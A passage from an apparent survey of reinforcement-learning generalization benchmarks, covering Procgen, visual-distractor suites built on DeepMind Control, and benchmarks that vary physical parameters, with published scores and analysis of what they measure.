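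Other tasks needed many more levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only part of the maze, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those and 87 percent of new ones. A gap remained at 20,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000.

### The 16 games of Procgen

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, in a harder version that no longer paints the character's speed onto the image. Cobbe and colleagues gave all 16 games the same image size and the same 15 actions, so that one training program can run on any of them. In every game, the seed selects the artwork and background. It also determines the following:

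| Game | What the player does | What the seed sets |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaches a coin at the far right | Platforms, crates and obstacles |
| StarPilot | Shoots enemies and dodges their fire | Types and timing of enemies and obstacles |
| CaveFlyer | Steers a ship through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets and goal |
| Dodgeball | Throws balls at enemies without touching walls | Rooms, and the number and placement of enemies |
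| FruitBot | Collects fruit and avoids other objects | Barriers, gates and objects |
| Chaser | Collects orbs in a maze while enemies give chase | Maze, and starting places of enemies |
| Miner | Digs for diamonds under falling boulders | Boulders, diamonds and exit |
| Jumper | Finds a carrot in an open world | Layout of the world |
| Leaper | Crosses roads and rivers | Number of lanes, and timing of cars and logs |
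| Maze | Finds a piece of cheese | Maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | When and where other fish appear |
| Heist | Collects keys to reach a locked-away gem | Maze, locks and keys |
| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars | Platforms, enemies and stars |
| Plunder | Sinks enemy ships but not friendly ones | Which ships are enemies, and when ships appear |
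| Ninja | Jumps between ledges to a mushroom | Ledges and bombs |
| BossFight | Destroys a much larger ship | The large ship's health and sequence of attacks |

A new level therefore brings both a state shift and an observation shift, while each game's rules and goal stay the same. Two games are near exceptions. In BossFight, the large ship's health varies, so each shot removes a different share of it, which is a mild dynamics shift. In Plunder, the choice of enemy ships would be a reward shift if the game didn't show the player which ships to target.

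Training and test levels come from the same generator with the same settings, so every kind of level in the test could also have appeared in training. Any regularity that holds in every training level because of the generator also holds in the test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just runs right can score as well as one that looks for the coin, unless a researcher moves the coin.

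Procgen has two difficulty settings, each with a recommended protocol:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels per game | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| GPU time for one PPO run | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |
| Test levels | Full range of the generator | Full range of the generator |

The setting changes the mix of levels, but individual levels still vary widely in difficulty. Most later papers use the easy setting because it takes less compute.

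### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each hard game. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones. The team recommended training on 500 levels because agents begin to do noticeably better on new levels near that point, and better methods still have plenty of room to improve.

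In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, scores on the training levels also rose as it grew. In supervised learning, training performance tends to fall as the training set grows, because a larger set is usually harder to fit. In CoinRun-Platforms, a variant of CoinRun with coins scattered over a larger level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The average score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9.

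Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a larger set contains more easy levels and skills learned there help on harder ones. Variety can also make it easier to find any reward. In each of eight games, they trained PPO on only one difficult level. After 200 million steps the agents had earned no reward, because random play almost never reached the goal.

### Larger networks and sharper images

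Cobbe and colleagues next varied the network while keeping the games and algorithm the same. They compared the small Nature-CNN with the IMPALA network at its normal width and with two and four times as many channels, the filtered versions of the image that each layer produces. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights. Wider IMPALA networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on new ones. The Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

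A smaller network can also generalize better if its design suits the task. In the IMPALA network, most of the weights sit in one layer that connects every position in the final filtered images to the rest of the network. A programming mistake once shrank this layer to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages each filtered image to a single number before that layer. At double width, the change reduces the network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. The largest version scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the IMPALA network, with 35 percent fewer weights. Averaging makes a network less sensitive to where an object appears, and the gains were largest in games where the view isn't centred on the character.

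The standard image of 64 by 64 pixels also limits what an agent can learn. At that size, it is hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) built a version of Procgen that draws the same levels at other resolutions. On the easy setting, the IMPALA network's best normalized test score was 0.527, at 80 by 80 pixels. The Impoola network reached 0.674 at 112 by 112, the highest resolution in the main comparison. Its training scores changed little as the resolution rose, so the improvement was mostly on new levels. For the widest Impoola network, the gap between training and test scores fell from about 0.3 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112. Training at 112 by 112 takes about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64.

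### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2020 used Procgen to compare complete training programs. Entrants submitted code, and the organizers ran it on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. The final round used the 16 public games and four new ones hidden from entrants. The hidden games guarded against methods that suited only the public games. They did not test whether an agent could play an unfamiliar game, since the code trained a new agent on each.

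The ten finalists competed in two tracks, one with 200 training levels per game and one with no limit. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* gives their mean normalized scores on 1,000 random levels per game:

| Entry, by rank with 200 levels | Base algorithm | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phasic policy gradient | 0.61 | 0.77 |
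| Second | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Eighth | Policy-on policy-off policy optimization | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Each score is the best of three attempts, so the scores somewhat overstate typical performance. The winning team used phasic policy gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates training the policy from training the value function. The team also shifted the images at random during training, rescaled the rewards and penalized the agent for doing nothing.

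The second-placed team kept the basic PPO algorithm but tuned its settings and network size, and added a penalty on large weights. This raised PPO's score from 0.20 to 0.53, a larger gain than many new algorithms report. When a paper compares a carefully tuned method with default PPO, the difference in scores may therefore come from the tuning.

The winner beat the baseline by about 0.40 in both tracks. Restricting training to 200 levels lowered the baseline's score by 0.17 and the winner's by 0.16, so most of the winner's gain seems to have come from learning more in 8 million steps rather than from coping better with few levels. The comparison is rough because teams could submit different code for each track. The eighth-placed entry, which came second with unlimited levels, scored 0.29 lower when the levels were limited.

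### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Procgen scores are comparable only if the difficulty, number of training levels, number of steps and method of averaging match. The clearest early comparison is by Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. It uses the hard setting with 500 training levels, and averages normalized test scores over all 16 games:

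| Agent | Training frames | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 0.22 |
| Prioritized level replay | 200 million | 0.35 |
| Prioritized level replay with automatically chosen image changes | 200 million | 0.49 |
| *Q*-learning | 30 million | 0.36 |
| MuZero | 30 million | 0.50 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 30 million | 0.64 |

The first four agents are model-free, meaning they learn how to act without learning to predict the results of their actions. MuZero learns a model that predicts future rewards and values, and uses it to search through possible actions before choosing one. In the last version, the model also learns to predict its own later internal representation of the game, so it can learn even when there is no reward.

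Anand and colleagues built the *Q*-learning agent to match MuZero as closely as possible in everything except the model. Adding a learned model without planning raised the agent's score from 0.36 to 0.45, and full MuZero reached 0.50. The comparison with PPO is less controlled because MuZero saw the last 15 images and had a different network, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come only from planning.

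The extra prediction tasks helped only when the training levels were varied enough. In one such task, the model must identify the image that follows from the agent's actions. With 500 training levels, adding this task raised MuZero's test score from 0.50 to 0.63. With 10 levels, the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.13, with one run for each score. When Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal training scores, those with extra prediction tasks still generally did better on new levels, so the benefit was not just faster learning.

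For later work, the easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps allows the best comparison. These are interquartile means over all 16 games:

| Agent | Year | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| VSOP | 2024 | 0.43 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 2024 | 0.70 |
| PPO with IMPALA network, best version | 2026 | 0.53 |
| PPO with Impoola network, best version | 2026 | 0.67 |

VSOP is a model-free method that varies its policy to explore where it is uncertain. For VSOP-3D+, Jesson and Jiang gave VSOP the last 16 images as input, a wider network, and filters that span time as well as space. A smaller version of the same changes did not help PPO, and made it worse in some games. They suggest that PPO doesn't collect new information fast enough to benefit from a larger network.

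The scores of 0.70 and 0.67 are too close to rank the two methods, because Jesson and Jiang averaged returns collected during training while the 2026 score comes from separate test episodes. The 2026 agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, so a large gap remains between training and test performance.

Scores on the hard setting show no clear trend after 2021 because researchers have changed the protocol in different ways. *Impoola* used 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps. Its 2026 successor gives the number of levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept the 500 levels but used eight games and 50 million steps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also used 500 levels, and found that a penalty favouring simpler functions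 improved generalization in the four games it tested. Even on the easy setting, scores are not always comparable, since *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each one by PPO's score.

Methods can still differ widely in performance on Procgen. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that represent game states in a curved space, which suits the many possible futures that branch from each action. They made training more stable, which raised the test return by 52 percent over earlier agents of this type.

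*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the most challenging Procgen games for generalization. In experiments by Anand and colleagues, every agent scored below zero on new Maze levels. Zero is the score of a policy that can't see the screen. That policy still finds the cheese about 40 percent of the time on the hard setting, probably because some mazes are tiny. MuZero scored −0.25, which means it found the cheese in only about 25 percent of new mazes, compared with about 75 percent of its training mazes.

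Better results are possible in these games, though. ExpGen, which explores when its policies disagree, clearly beat PPO in both, and higher resolution also helped. How hard a game is also depends on the method. MuZero scored only 0.17 on new Plunder levels, but adding a prediction task raised its score to 0.94, which nearly solves the game.

### What a higher Procgen score leaves open

Because a seed changes many features of a level at once, a higher score doesn't show which of those changes the agent now handles better. Two methods could each raise the success rate on new CoinRun levels from 70 to 80 percent, one by training the agent to stop mistaking parts of the background for platforms and the other by training it to jump over wider gaps.

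Trumpp and colleagues found that higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, and least in games such as CoinRun, where the important obstacles are already visible at 64 by 64 pixels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the games also differ in many other ways.

The 2026 experiments give stronger evidence because they changed the resolution and kept the levels and rules the same, so sharper images must have caused the gains. The team also measured how much each pixel influenced the Impoola agent's choice of action in StarPilot. The share of the image with little influence rose from about 72 percent at the standard resolution to 82 percent at 112 by 112. Most of the remaining influence came from the player's ship, nearby enemies and their shots. This suggests that the agent relied less on the background at the higher resolution,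 but it does not show that the agent would ignore a background unlike any it had seen.

Procgen has a few coarse settings, such as one that removes all backgrounds, but none for details such as the width of a gap or the number of enemies.

### Other level generators

Five other well-known environments also generate their levels, and they differ in how much the researcher can control:

| Environment | What the program generates | What the researcher can set | Usual protocol |
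|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Small grid rooms with walls, doors and keys | The task, the size of the grid and often the number of obstacles | A new layout in each episode |
| NetHack | A deep dungeon with monsters and items | Mainly the seed and the type of character | A new dungeon in each episode |
| Craftax | A survival world with dungeons below it | Mainly the seed | A new world in each episode, often for a billion training steps |
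| MiniHack | Small tasks built from NetHack's parts | Almost any part of a level | Depends on the task, often a new level in each episode |
| Obstacle Tower | The floors of a 3D tower | Visual theme, lighting and difficulty | Separate towers for training and testing |

In NetHack and Craftax, an agent rarely sees the same world twice, so its training score is already close to its score on new levels. These games are difficult because the agent must survive and plan over thousands of steps. A low score usually means the agent hasn't learned the game well, not that it has memorized particular worlds.

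Researchers can make MiniGrid a much stricter test by limiting the number of training layouts. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each agent for 2 million steps on a single layout of a task called SimpleCrossing, then tested it on 1,000 others. The goal was to use an agent's network weights to predict how well it generalizes, which required agents that ranged from complete failure to good generalization. Training on several layouts would have made the agents too similar.

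MiniHack and Obstacle Tower come closest to separating the causes of a failure, because they combine a generator with direct control over the levels. Obstacle Tower tests a mixture of vision, control and planning, so its overall score is as hard to interpret as Procgen's. But the Obstacle Tower paper also proposes a stricter test, with both new layouts and a visual theme that never appeared in training. An agent that does well on new towers in familiar themes but fails in the new theme has trouble with the unfamiliar appearance, which Procgen's standard test would not reveal.

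## Benchmarks with distracting visual backgrounds

Unlike Procgen, benchmarks with visual distractors change only the image. A distractor is a visible feature that affects neither the dynamics nor the reward, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot or the colour of the robot's limbs.

Most of these benchmarks extend the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control), a set of simulated robot tasks. In Walker Walk, for example, the agent moves the joints of a two-legged body and earns more reward the better it walks. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, each worth a reward of at most 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000. The ordinary version of each task always has the same background, lighting and colours.

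### One task with many appearances

In CMDP terms, the context *c* affects only what the agent observes:

*o* = *φ*(*s*, *c*)

For a video background, *c* fixes the clip and the frame where it starts. The elapsed time, which is part of *s*, then determines the current frame.

Let *π*\*(*s*) be the best action in state *s*. Suppose that a single function *d* can recover the state from the image in every context (or from the last few images):

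*d*(*φ*(*s*, *c*)) = *s* for every *s* and *c*

A policy that takes the action *π*\*(*d*(*o*)) is then optimal in every context, so the benchmark satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. The walking task is the same against every background, so if an agent walks well against one and falls over against another, the cause must be how it processes the image. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to define a visual version of the generalization gap.

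### The main suites

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) replaces the black background of Atari games with videos of driving cars, to add some real-world complexity to a simulator that anyone can run. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) introduces the DMC-Remastered suite, which changes the graphics of DM Control itself, using a "visual seed" to select everything from the floor texture to the lighting.

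*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), which tests colours and video backgrounds separately. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added camera movement and made the strength of each kind of distraction adjustable. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended these tests to driving, indoor navigation, robot arms and robot hands.

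| Suite | What varies | How strongly | Distractors in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural video backgrounds | Background | Video replaces all black pixels | Yes, from the same 840 videos as in the test |
| DMC-Remastered | Floor, background, body colour, camera, lighting | Any body colour and hundreds of floor textures, but only small camera changes | Not in the main test |
| DMControl-GB | Colours or background | Two levels of each; the harder video level also replaces the floor | No |
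| Distracting Control Suite | Background, colours, camera | A scale from 0 to 1, with up to 60 videos | Yes in the standard benchmark, no in a separate experiment |
| RL-ViGen | Appearance, lighting, camera, scene layout, robot body | Up to three levels, depending on the task | No |

### Distractors in training or only at test

If distractors appear in training, the agent sees similar poses against many backgrounds, so it can learn from the data that the background doesn't affect its reward. The difficulty is learning the task from cluttered images. Zhang and colleagues draw their training and test backgrounds from the same set, so their scores measure how well an agent learns from cluttered images, not how well it performs on new videos.

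If distractors appear only at test time, the agent trains in a single context. Like the corridor robot that trained only between grey walls, it gets no evidence about how to respond to anything else. The designer has to supply that information, for example by distorting the training images or starting from a network trained on other images.

Stone and colleagues tested the same methods with and without distractions during training. When agents trained without distractions, the best methods lost half their score once colour changes reached a strength of 0.6 or camera changes reached 0.2. Blending in less than 10 percent of a new background video also halved their score. Training with distractions helped with camera changes and especially with backgrounds, but not with colours. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then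 levelled off.

The choice also affected which method did best. Stone and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and QT-Opt, both trained with randomly cropped images. On the ordinary tasks, the two algorithms scored about the same, 836 and 820. SAC appeared more robust to new colours when training had no distractions. But in the easy version of the combined benchmark, where static distractions also appear during training, QT-Opt scored 317 and SAC 182.

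Moving backgrounds can also cause problems for agents that learn by predicting what comes next, because a video is partly predictable and a network can improve its predictions by representing the video instead of the robot. *StarWM* (2026) separates this problem from ordinary clutter by comparing a playing video with backgrounds drawn independently for each frame, which are impossible to predict. It allows 3 million training steps with the playing video and 1 million with the random backgrounds.

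A method that can filter out the distractors used in training may still fail on new ones. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) notes that most work on distractor-robust world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions, addresses the kinds of distractors already present in training.

### Observational overfitting

An agent overfits to its observations when it relies on features that correlate with reward in training but are irrelevant to the task. The *Sonic* agent that used the on-screen timer is one example. Song and colleagues also found that clouds and background textures influenced that agent's decisions. In a side-scrolling game, the scenery moves backwards as the character moves forwards, so it reliably indicates progress in the training levels.

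The same can happen in DM Control, even though its standard background never changes. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on shadows, which may correlate with reward during training but be absent at test time.

The family of environments that Song and colleagues built from one MDP isolates this effect. Its observation function is

*φ*(*s*, *c*) = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*(*s*, *c*))

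Here *f* gives the shared features, *g* gives the varying ones, and *h* combines them. Both *f* and *g* depend on the true state, so within one context *g* can be as informative as *f*. A pasted video, by contrast, is unrelated to what the robot is doing.

A one-dimensional example shows how the agent goes wrong. A controller must push an object back towards zero, and the best action is −*s*, where *s* is the object's position. The controller sees two numbers, *f* = *s* and *g* = *ws*, where *w* depends on the context. Its action is

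*a* = *k*₁*f* + *k*₂*g*

In a single training context with *w* = 1, any weights that add up to −1 are perfect. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally because the two inputs are identical, and each ends at −½. In a test context with *w* = −1, the action is then always −½*s* + ½*s* = 0. Training in both contexts would leave only one perfect solution, *k*₁ = −1 and *k*₂ = 0, which ignores the misleading input.

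Song and colleagues studied a larger version, the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. By default, their observations had 100 relevant dimensions and 1,000 irrelevant ones. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent can't remove the misleading component. In experiments with the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

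Song and colleagues narrowed the gap by replacing the controller's single matrix with a product of several. This adds weights but no new behaviours, since a product of matrices is itself a matrix. The gap shrank apparently because gradient descent on the larger network tends to find solutions with smaller overall weights. Wider or deeper networks also helped in several simulated control tasks and in CoinRun, although the benefit depended on the task and the type of network.

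In another experiment, convolutional networks received only the irrelevant part of the observation, so they could score well only by memorizing each level. The small Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA network couldn't memorize even 2. The order was reversed on the normal version of the task, where the larger IMPALA network generalized best. The larger networks' advantage therefore seems to come from a design that makes this kind of memorization harder.

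However, a larger network does not always perform better. When Song and colleagues trained standard image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels, a 152-layer network did no better on new levels than a similar 50-layer one. Zhang and colleagues turned image classification into a task in which an agent uncovers a picture piece by piece. On this task, replacing a three-layer network with an 18-layer one greatly reduced the scores of two of the three algorithms they tested.

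### How far scores fall

Grigsby and Qi trained SAC agents on the standard appearance of DM Control and then changed one feature at a time. Some agents trained with random cropping only, and others also with random colour changes:

| What changes in the test | Ball in Cup, cropping only | Ball in Cup, with colour changes | Walker Walk, cropping only | Walker Walk, with colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
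| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 919 | 925 |
| Lighting | 919 | 955 | 830 | 905 |
| Camera | 873 | 890 | 518 | 460 |
| Body colour | 261 | 928 | 551 | 853 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 | 31 | 535 |
| Background | 119 | 509 | 106 | 240 |
| Everything | 103 | 322 | 28 | 72 |

Lighting had little effect, but a new floor alone made the walker fail almost completely. Training with colour changes largely solved new body colours and, in Ball in Cup, new floors. It helped less with backgrounds and didn't help the walker with camera changes.

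Scores on DMControl-GB depend heavily on how much of the image changes. In Walker Walk, an agent trained with cropping scored 606 when a video replaced only the sky and 56 when it replaced the whole background. Hansen and Wang's own method, SODA, scored 768 and 381 in the same two tests. SODA trains the network to represent a distorted image the same way as the original, while the policy learns only from images without the distortion. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later studies indicate that an agent needs strong distortions of this kind to do well on the benchmark.

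Several distractions together do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy version of the Distracting Control Suite with moving distractions, QT-Opt kept 80 percent of its score with camera changes, 97 percent with colour changes and 87 percent with video backgrounds. If the effects were independent, it would keep

0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68

of its score with all three. It kept only 0.42. At medium strength, the best method scored 103, barely more than an agent whose camera faced away from the scene.

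A policy can also keep its score by ignoring the image. Zhang and colleagues first tested video backgrounds on simulated robots from another suite, MuJoCo, and found only small drops. They then replaced the whole image with random noise, and two of their algorithms learned equally good policies. The agents had learned fixed patterns of movement that worked without any feedback, so Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their benchmark and recommended the noise test for others.

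### Recent scores and pretrained encoders

The broadest recent comparison is by Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*. They trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of distraction from RL-ViGen, where most earlier work had used two. These are mean scores over six DM Control tasks and four robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator, for seven of the nine methods:

| Method | Learns a world model? | DM Control | Robosuite |
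|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Yes | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | No | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | No | 726 | 83 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626 | 41 |
| Dr. G | Yes | 624 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR is a modified TD-MPC2, so the difference between their rows is the clearest evidence that the method works. Agents that plan with a world model are especially vulnerable to distracting backgrounds, because an error in reading the first image carries over into every later prediction. VIGOR trains the model to predict the same future from a heavily distorted image as from a nearly clean one. A variant that heavily distorted every training image, instead of half of them, reached only 48 percent of VIGOR's score on DM Control.

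VIGOR beat the next-best method by only 3.4 percent on DM Control but by 44 percent on Robosuite. However, its interquartile mean on Robosuite was 59, less than half its mean of 132. A minority of high scores therefore accounts for much of the average, and the robot-arm tasks are far from solved.

Rankings also change between comparisons. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) introduced Dr. G and reports that it beat every baseline on the harder video level of DMControl-GB. In the broader 2026 comparison, Dr. G scored below DreamerV3 on both sets of tasks. On the Distracting Control Suite, *TaskSense* (2026) reports that its method is much more robust than DreamerV3 to moving natural backgrounds and scores similarly on the ordinary tasks.

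None of the nine methods that Park and colleagues compared is built around a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on images from another dataset. Yuan and colleagues tested one such method, PIE-G, which uses a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It did best at navigating realistic indoor scenes and was particularly good at robot-hand tasks, which depend on fine visual detail. It did worse when driving in the dark. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet pictures contain mostly fine detail, which night scenes lack. SRM, a method that removes random bands of detail from its training images, did best at driving.

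Even a pretrained encoder passes different numbers to the policy when the scene changes. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that in networks trained on a fixed appearance, new visuals mostly shifted these numbers along the few directions in which they had varied most during training. The same was true of DINOv2, a pretrained encoder, under mild to moderate changes. The researchers then improved scores under unfamiliar visuals on Procgen and two RL-ViGen tasks by adding random noise along those directions during training, without changing the encoder.

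### When the camera moves

A camera change affects only the observation function, but it can hide part of the state. At full strength, the Distracting Control Suite can turn the camera by up to 90 degrees and place it at 0.5 to 2.5 times its normal distance. Viewed head-on, a running cheetah's front legs can hide its back legs. No policy can then recover the full state from the image, so a lower score doesn't show that the agent relied on irrelevant features.

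Two different states can also look the same. A pole that leans by 10 degrees looks upright if the camera tilts by the same angle, unless something else in the image shows which way is up. If the camera moves during the episode, the agent must also distinguish the robot's movement from the camera's.

Grigsby and Qi avoided the worst of this by generating many examples and limiting the camera range so that important information stayed visible. Small camera changes can still be difficult, though. Stone and colleagues' best agents lost half their score at a strength of 0.2, which rotates the camera by at most 18 degrees in each direction and moves it up to 10 percent closer or 30 percent farther away. Most of the body should still be visible at that range, so much of the loss probably comes from the agent.

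Background changes can also remove useful information. Stone and colleagues made the floor partly or fully transparent in several tasks so that the video would show through. Some of RL-ViGen's tests go beyond observation shift. Yuan and colleagues point out that a new road layout or robot arm can also change the transitions or the actions. No method they tested did well on either the new layouts or the new arms.

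### Are pasted videos realistic?

In benchmarks that paste a video behind a robot, the video casts no light on the robot and never passes in front of it. In real scenes, a lamp changes the colour of the robot as well as the wall, and a second cup on the table may look just like the one the robot should pick up. Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers risk overfitting their methods to the older suites, and their results support this concern. SGQN, which learns to keep the important parts of the image and discard the background, was ineffective in first-person navigation, where the agent's body isn't in view, but it performed best under large camera changes.

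The objection is a good reason not to use a DMControl-GB score to predict how an agent will perform on a real robot. RL-ViGen doesn't show this either, since Yuan and colleagues tested its agents only in simulation. Pasted video backgrounds are still useful for diagnosis. If a walker falls over because the sky behind it has changed, its policy depends on something it should ignore, however artificial the new sky is. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a method could succeed by filtering out anything that looks like a background.

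Some newer suites use distractors that are harder to separate from the task. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that look like the real target to tasks such as pushing a block, with nine levels of difficulty. Zelezetsky and colleagues' small platform game, LSP-Env, includes lookalikes of the agent's character and lets users vary them separately from the background. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) also tests visual generalization along known axes of variation.

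## Benchmarks that vary physical parameters

Physical parameters such as a walking robot's mass or motor strength belong to the transition function, so changing them causes a dynamics shift and usually changes the best action. Invariance, meaning the same behaviour whatever the value of a feature, is therefore the right aim for the video behind the robot but not for its mass. The agent must either work out the parameter and adjust to it, or settle for cautious behaviour that works tolerably across the whole range.

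### Why the best action changes

Suppose an agent must stop a rolling cart of mass *m*. It pushes with force *F* for one second at a time, which changes the cart's velocity from *v* to

*v*′ = *v* + *F*/*m*

The push that stops the cart in one step is *F* = −*mv*, so the best action is proportional to the mass. An agent that trained only with a 1 kg cart learns *F* = −*v*. With another cart, this push gives

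*v*′ = *v*(1 − 1/*m*)

Under the same policy, a 2 kg cart loses half its speed at each step and gradually stops. A 0.5 kg cart reverses direction at full speed and never settles, and a 0.4 kg cart goes 50 percent faster after every push.

If the mass can be anything from 0.5 to 2 kg and the agent can't observe it, the agent can avoid overshooting by always pushing as if the cart weighed 0.5 kg, but a 2 kg cart then loses only a quarter of its speed per step. An agent with memory can calculate the mass after one push, *m* = *F*/(*v*′ − *v*), and stop the cart with the next.

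Motor strength multiplies the force, so doubling both the mass and the motor strength leaves the acceleration unchanged. Gravity and friction add their own accelerations, and a pole's length affects how fast it tips over.

Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pendulum under default conditions, then multiplied one parameter at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference, but changing gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed hurt performance much more. All of these tests required extrapolation because the agent had trained with a single value of each parameter.

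### The benchmarks and their splits

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) builds a benchmark from four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two simulated robots. Each task has three versions. The fixed version keeps every parameter at its default value. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. The extreme version draws each one from just above or just below that interval. For an agent trained on the random version, testing on the same version measures interpolation, and testing on the extreme version measures extrapolation. Because the extreme version makes every parameter extreme at once, no test combines a familiar value of one parameter with an unfamiliar value of another.

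The Real-World RL suite, from 2020, adds difficulties of deployed systems to DM Control tasks. These include delays, sensor noise and parameters, such as pole length, that change between episodes. The researcher chooses a parameter's range and how often its value changes. In CausalWorld, also from 2020, a three-fingered robot builds shapes out of blocks. The benchmark provides two separate ranges for variables such as the blocks' mass and size, so researchers can train an agent in one range and test it in the other.

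Benjamins and colleagues released CARL, a library that lets researchers adjust the parameters of 20 existing environments. Of its 145 parameters, 99 percent affect the dynamics and only 4 percent affect the reward. Researchers set the training and test ranges and decide whether the agent can see the values.

In *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), agents control the acceleration of some of the vehicles at an intersection with traffic lights, to cut the emissions of all the traffic without delaying it much. The simulations reproduce 16,334 real intersections in ten US cities, and varying factors such as temperature, traffic flow and vehicle type gives about a million scenarios. Agents trained in one city can be tested on new intersections there or in another city. Moving to another city changes the distribution of intersections, but it isn't strictly extrapolation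 because many of them may resemble those in training. Jayawardana and colleagues found that popular algorithms for controlling many agents at once generalized poorly.

### Randomizing the parameters in training

Domain randomization draws new parameters for each training episode, usually without showing them to the agent. Packer and colleagues trained agents this way using PPO and A2C, an older algorithm that also learns a policy and a value function. Both interpolated fairly well but had more trouble extrapolating.

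They compared these ordinary algorithms with two methods designed for generalization. EPOpt trains a policy to cope with difficult environments. It runs episodes in many environments but learns only from the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10 in every 100. RL² uses a recurrent network that receives its previous action and reward as inputs, so that it can infer which environment it is in.

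The ordinary algorithms generalized better overall than either specialized method. EPOpt improved both interpolation and extrapolation only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions, and with one of the two network designs. The RL² agents were difficult to train and never matched the ordinary algorithms given the same amount of training. These results are a good reason to include plain domain randomization in every comparison. They are weaker evidence against inferring the environment from experience, because we can't tell whether inference helps by testing an agent that hasn't learned the task.

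Randomization can also lower performance within the trained range. Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths without giving it the length, and trained a separate specialist for each length. They tested the agents on those same 64 lengths. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists on average and completed about 40 percent fewer episodes. The difference was smaller on the pendulum.

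### Giving the policy the true parameters

The theory of hidden context suggests adding the parameters to the observation, but doing so has had mixed results. When Benjamins and colleagues varied the viscosity around a walking robot, agents given the parameters learned faster and reached higher returns. When they varied the length of a pendulum, adding the parameters made no meaningful difference on average, and the agent without them did far better on some lengths. Neither comparison reports interpolation and extrapolation separately, but a third does.

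In that experiment, the agent balanced a pole while the pole's length and the time between decisions varied. Agents interpolated fairly well with or without the parameters as input. Both also handled a good part of the area outside the trained range, and the agent that saw the parameters handled more of it. Neither reliably handled new combinations of familiar values or extrapolation in general. When the pole's length varied together with gravity, the agent without the parameters did much better than the one with them. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out, since stronger gravity tips a pole over faster and a longer pole tips more slowly, so the parameters would give the agent nothing useful.

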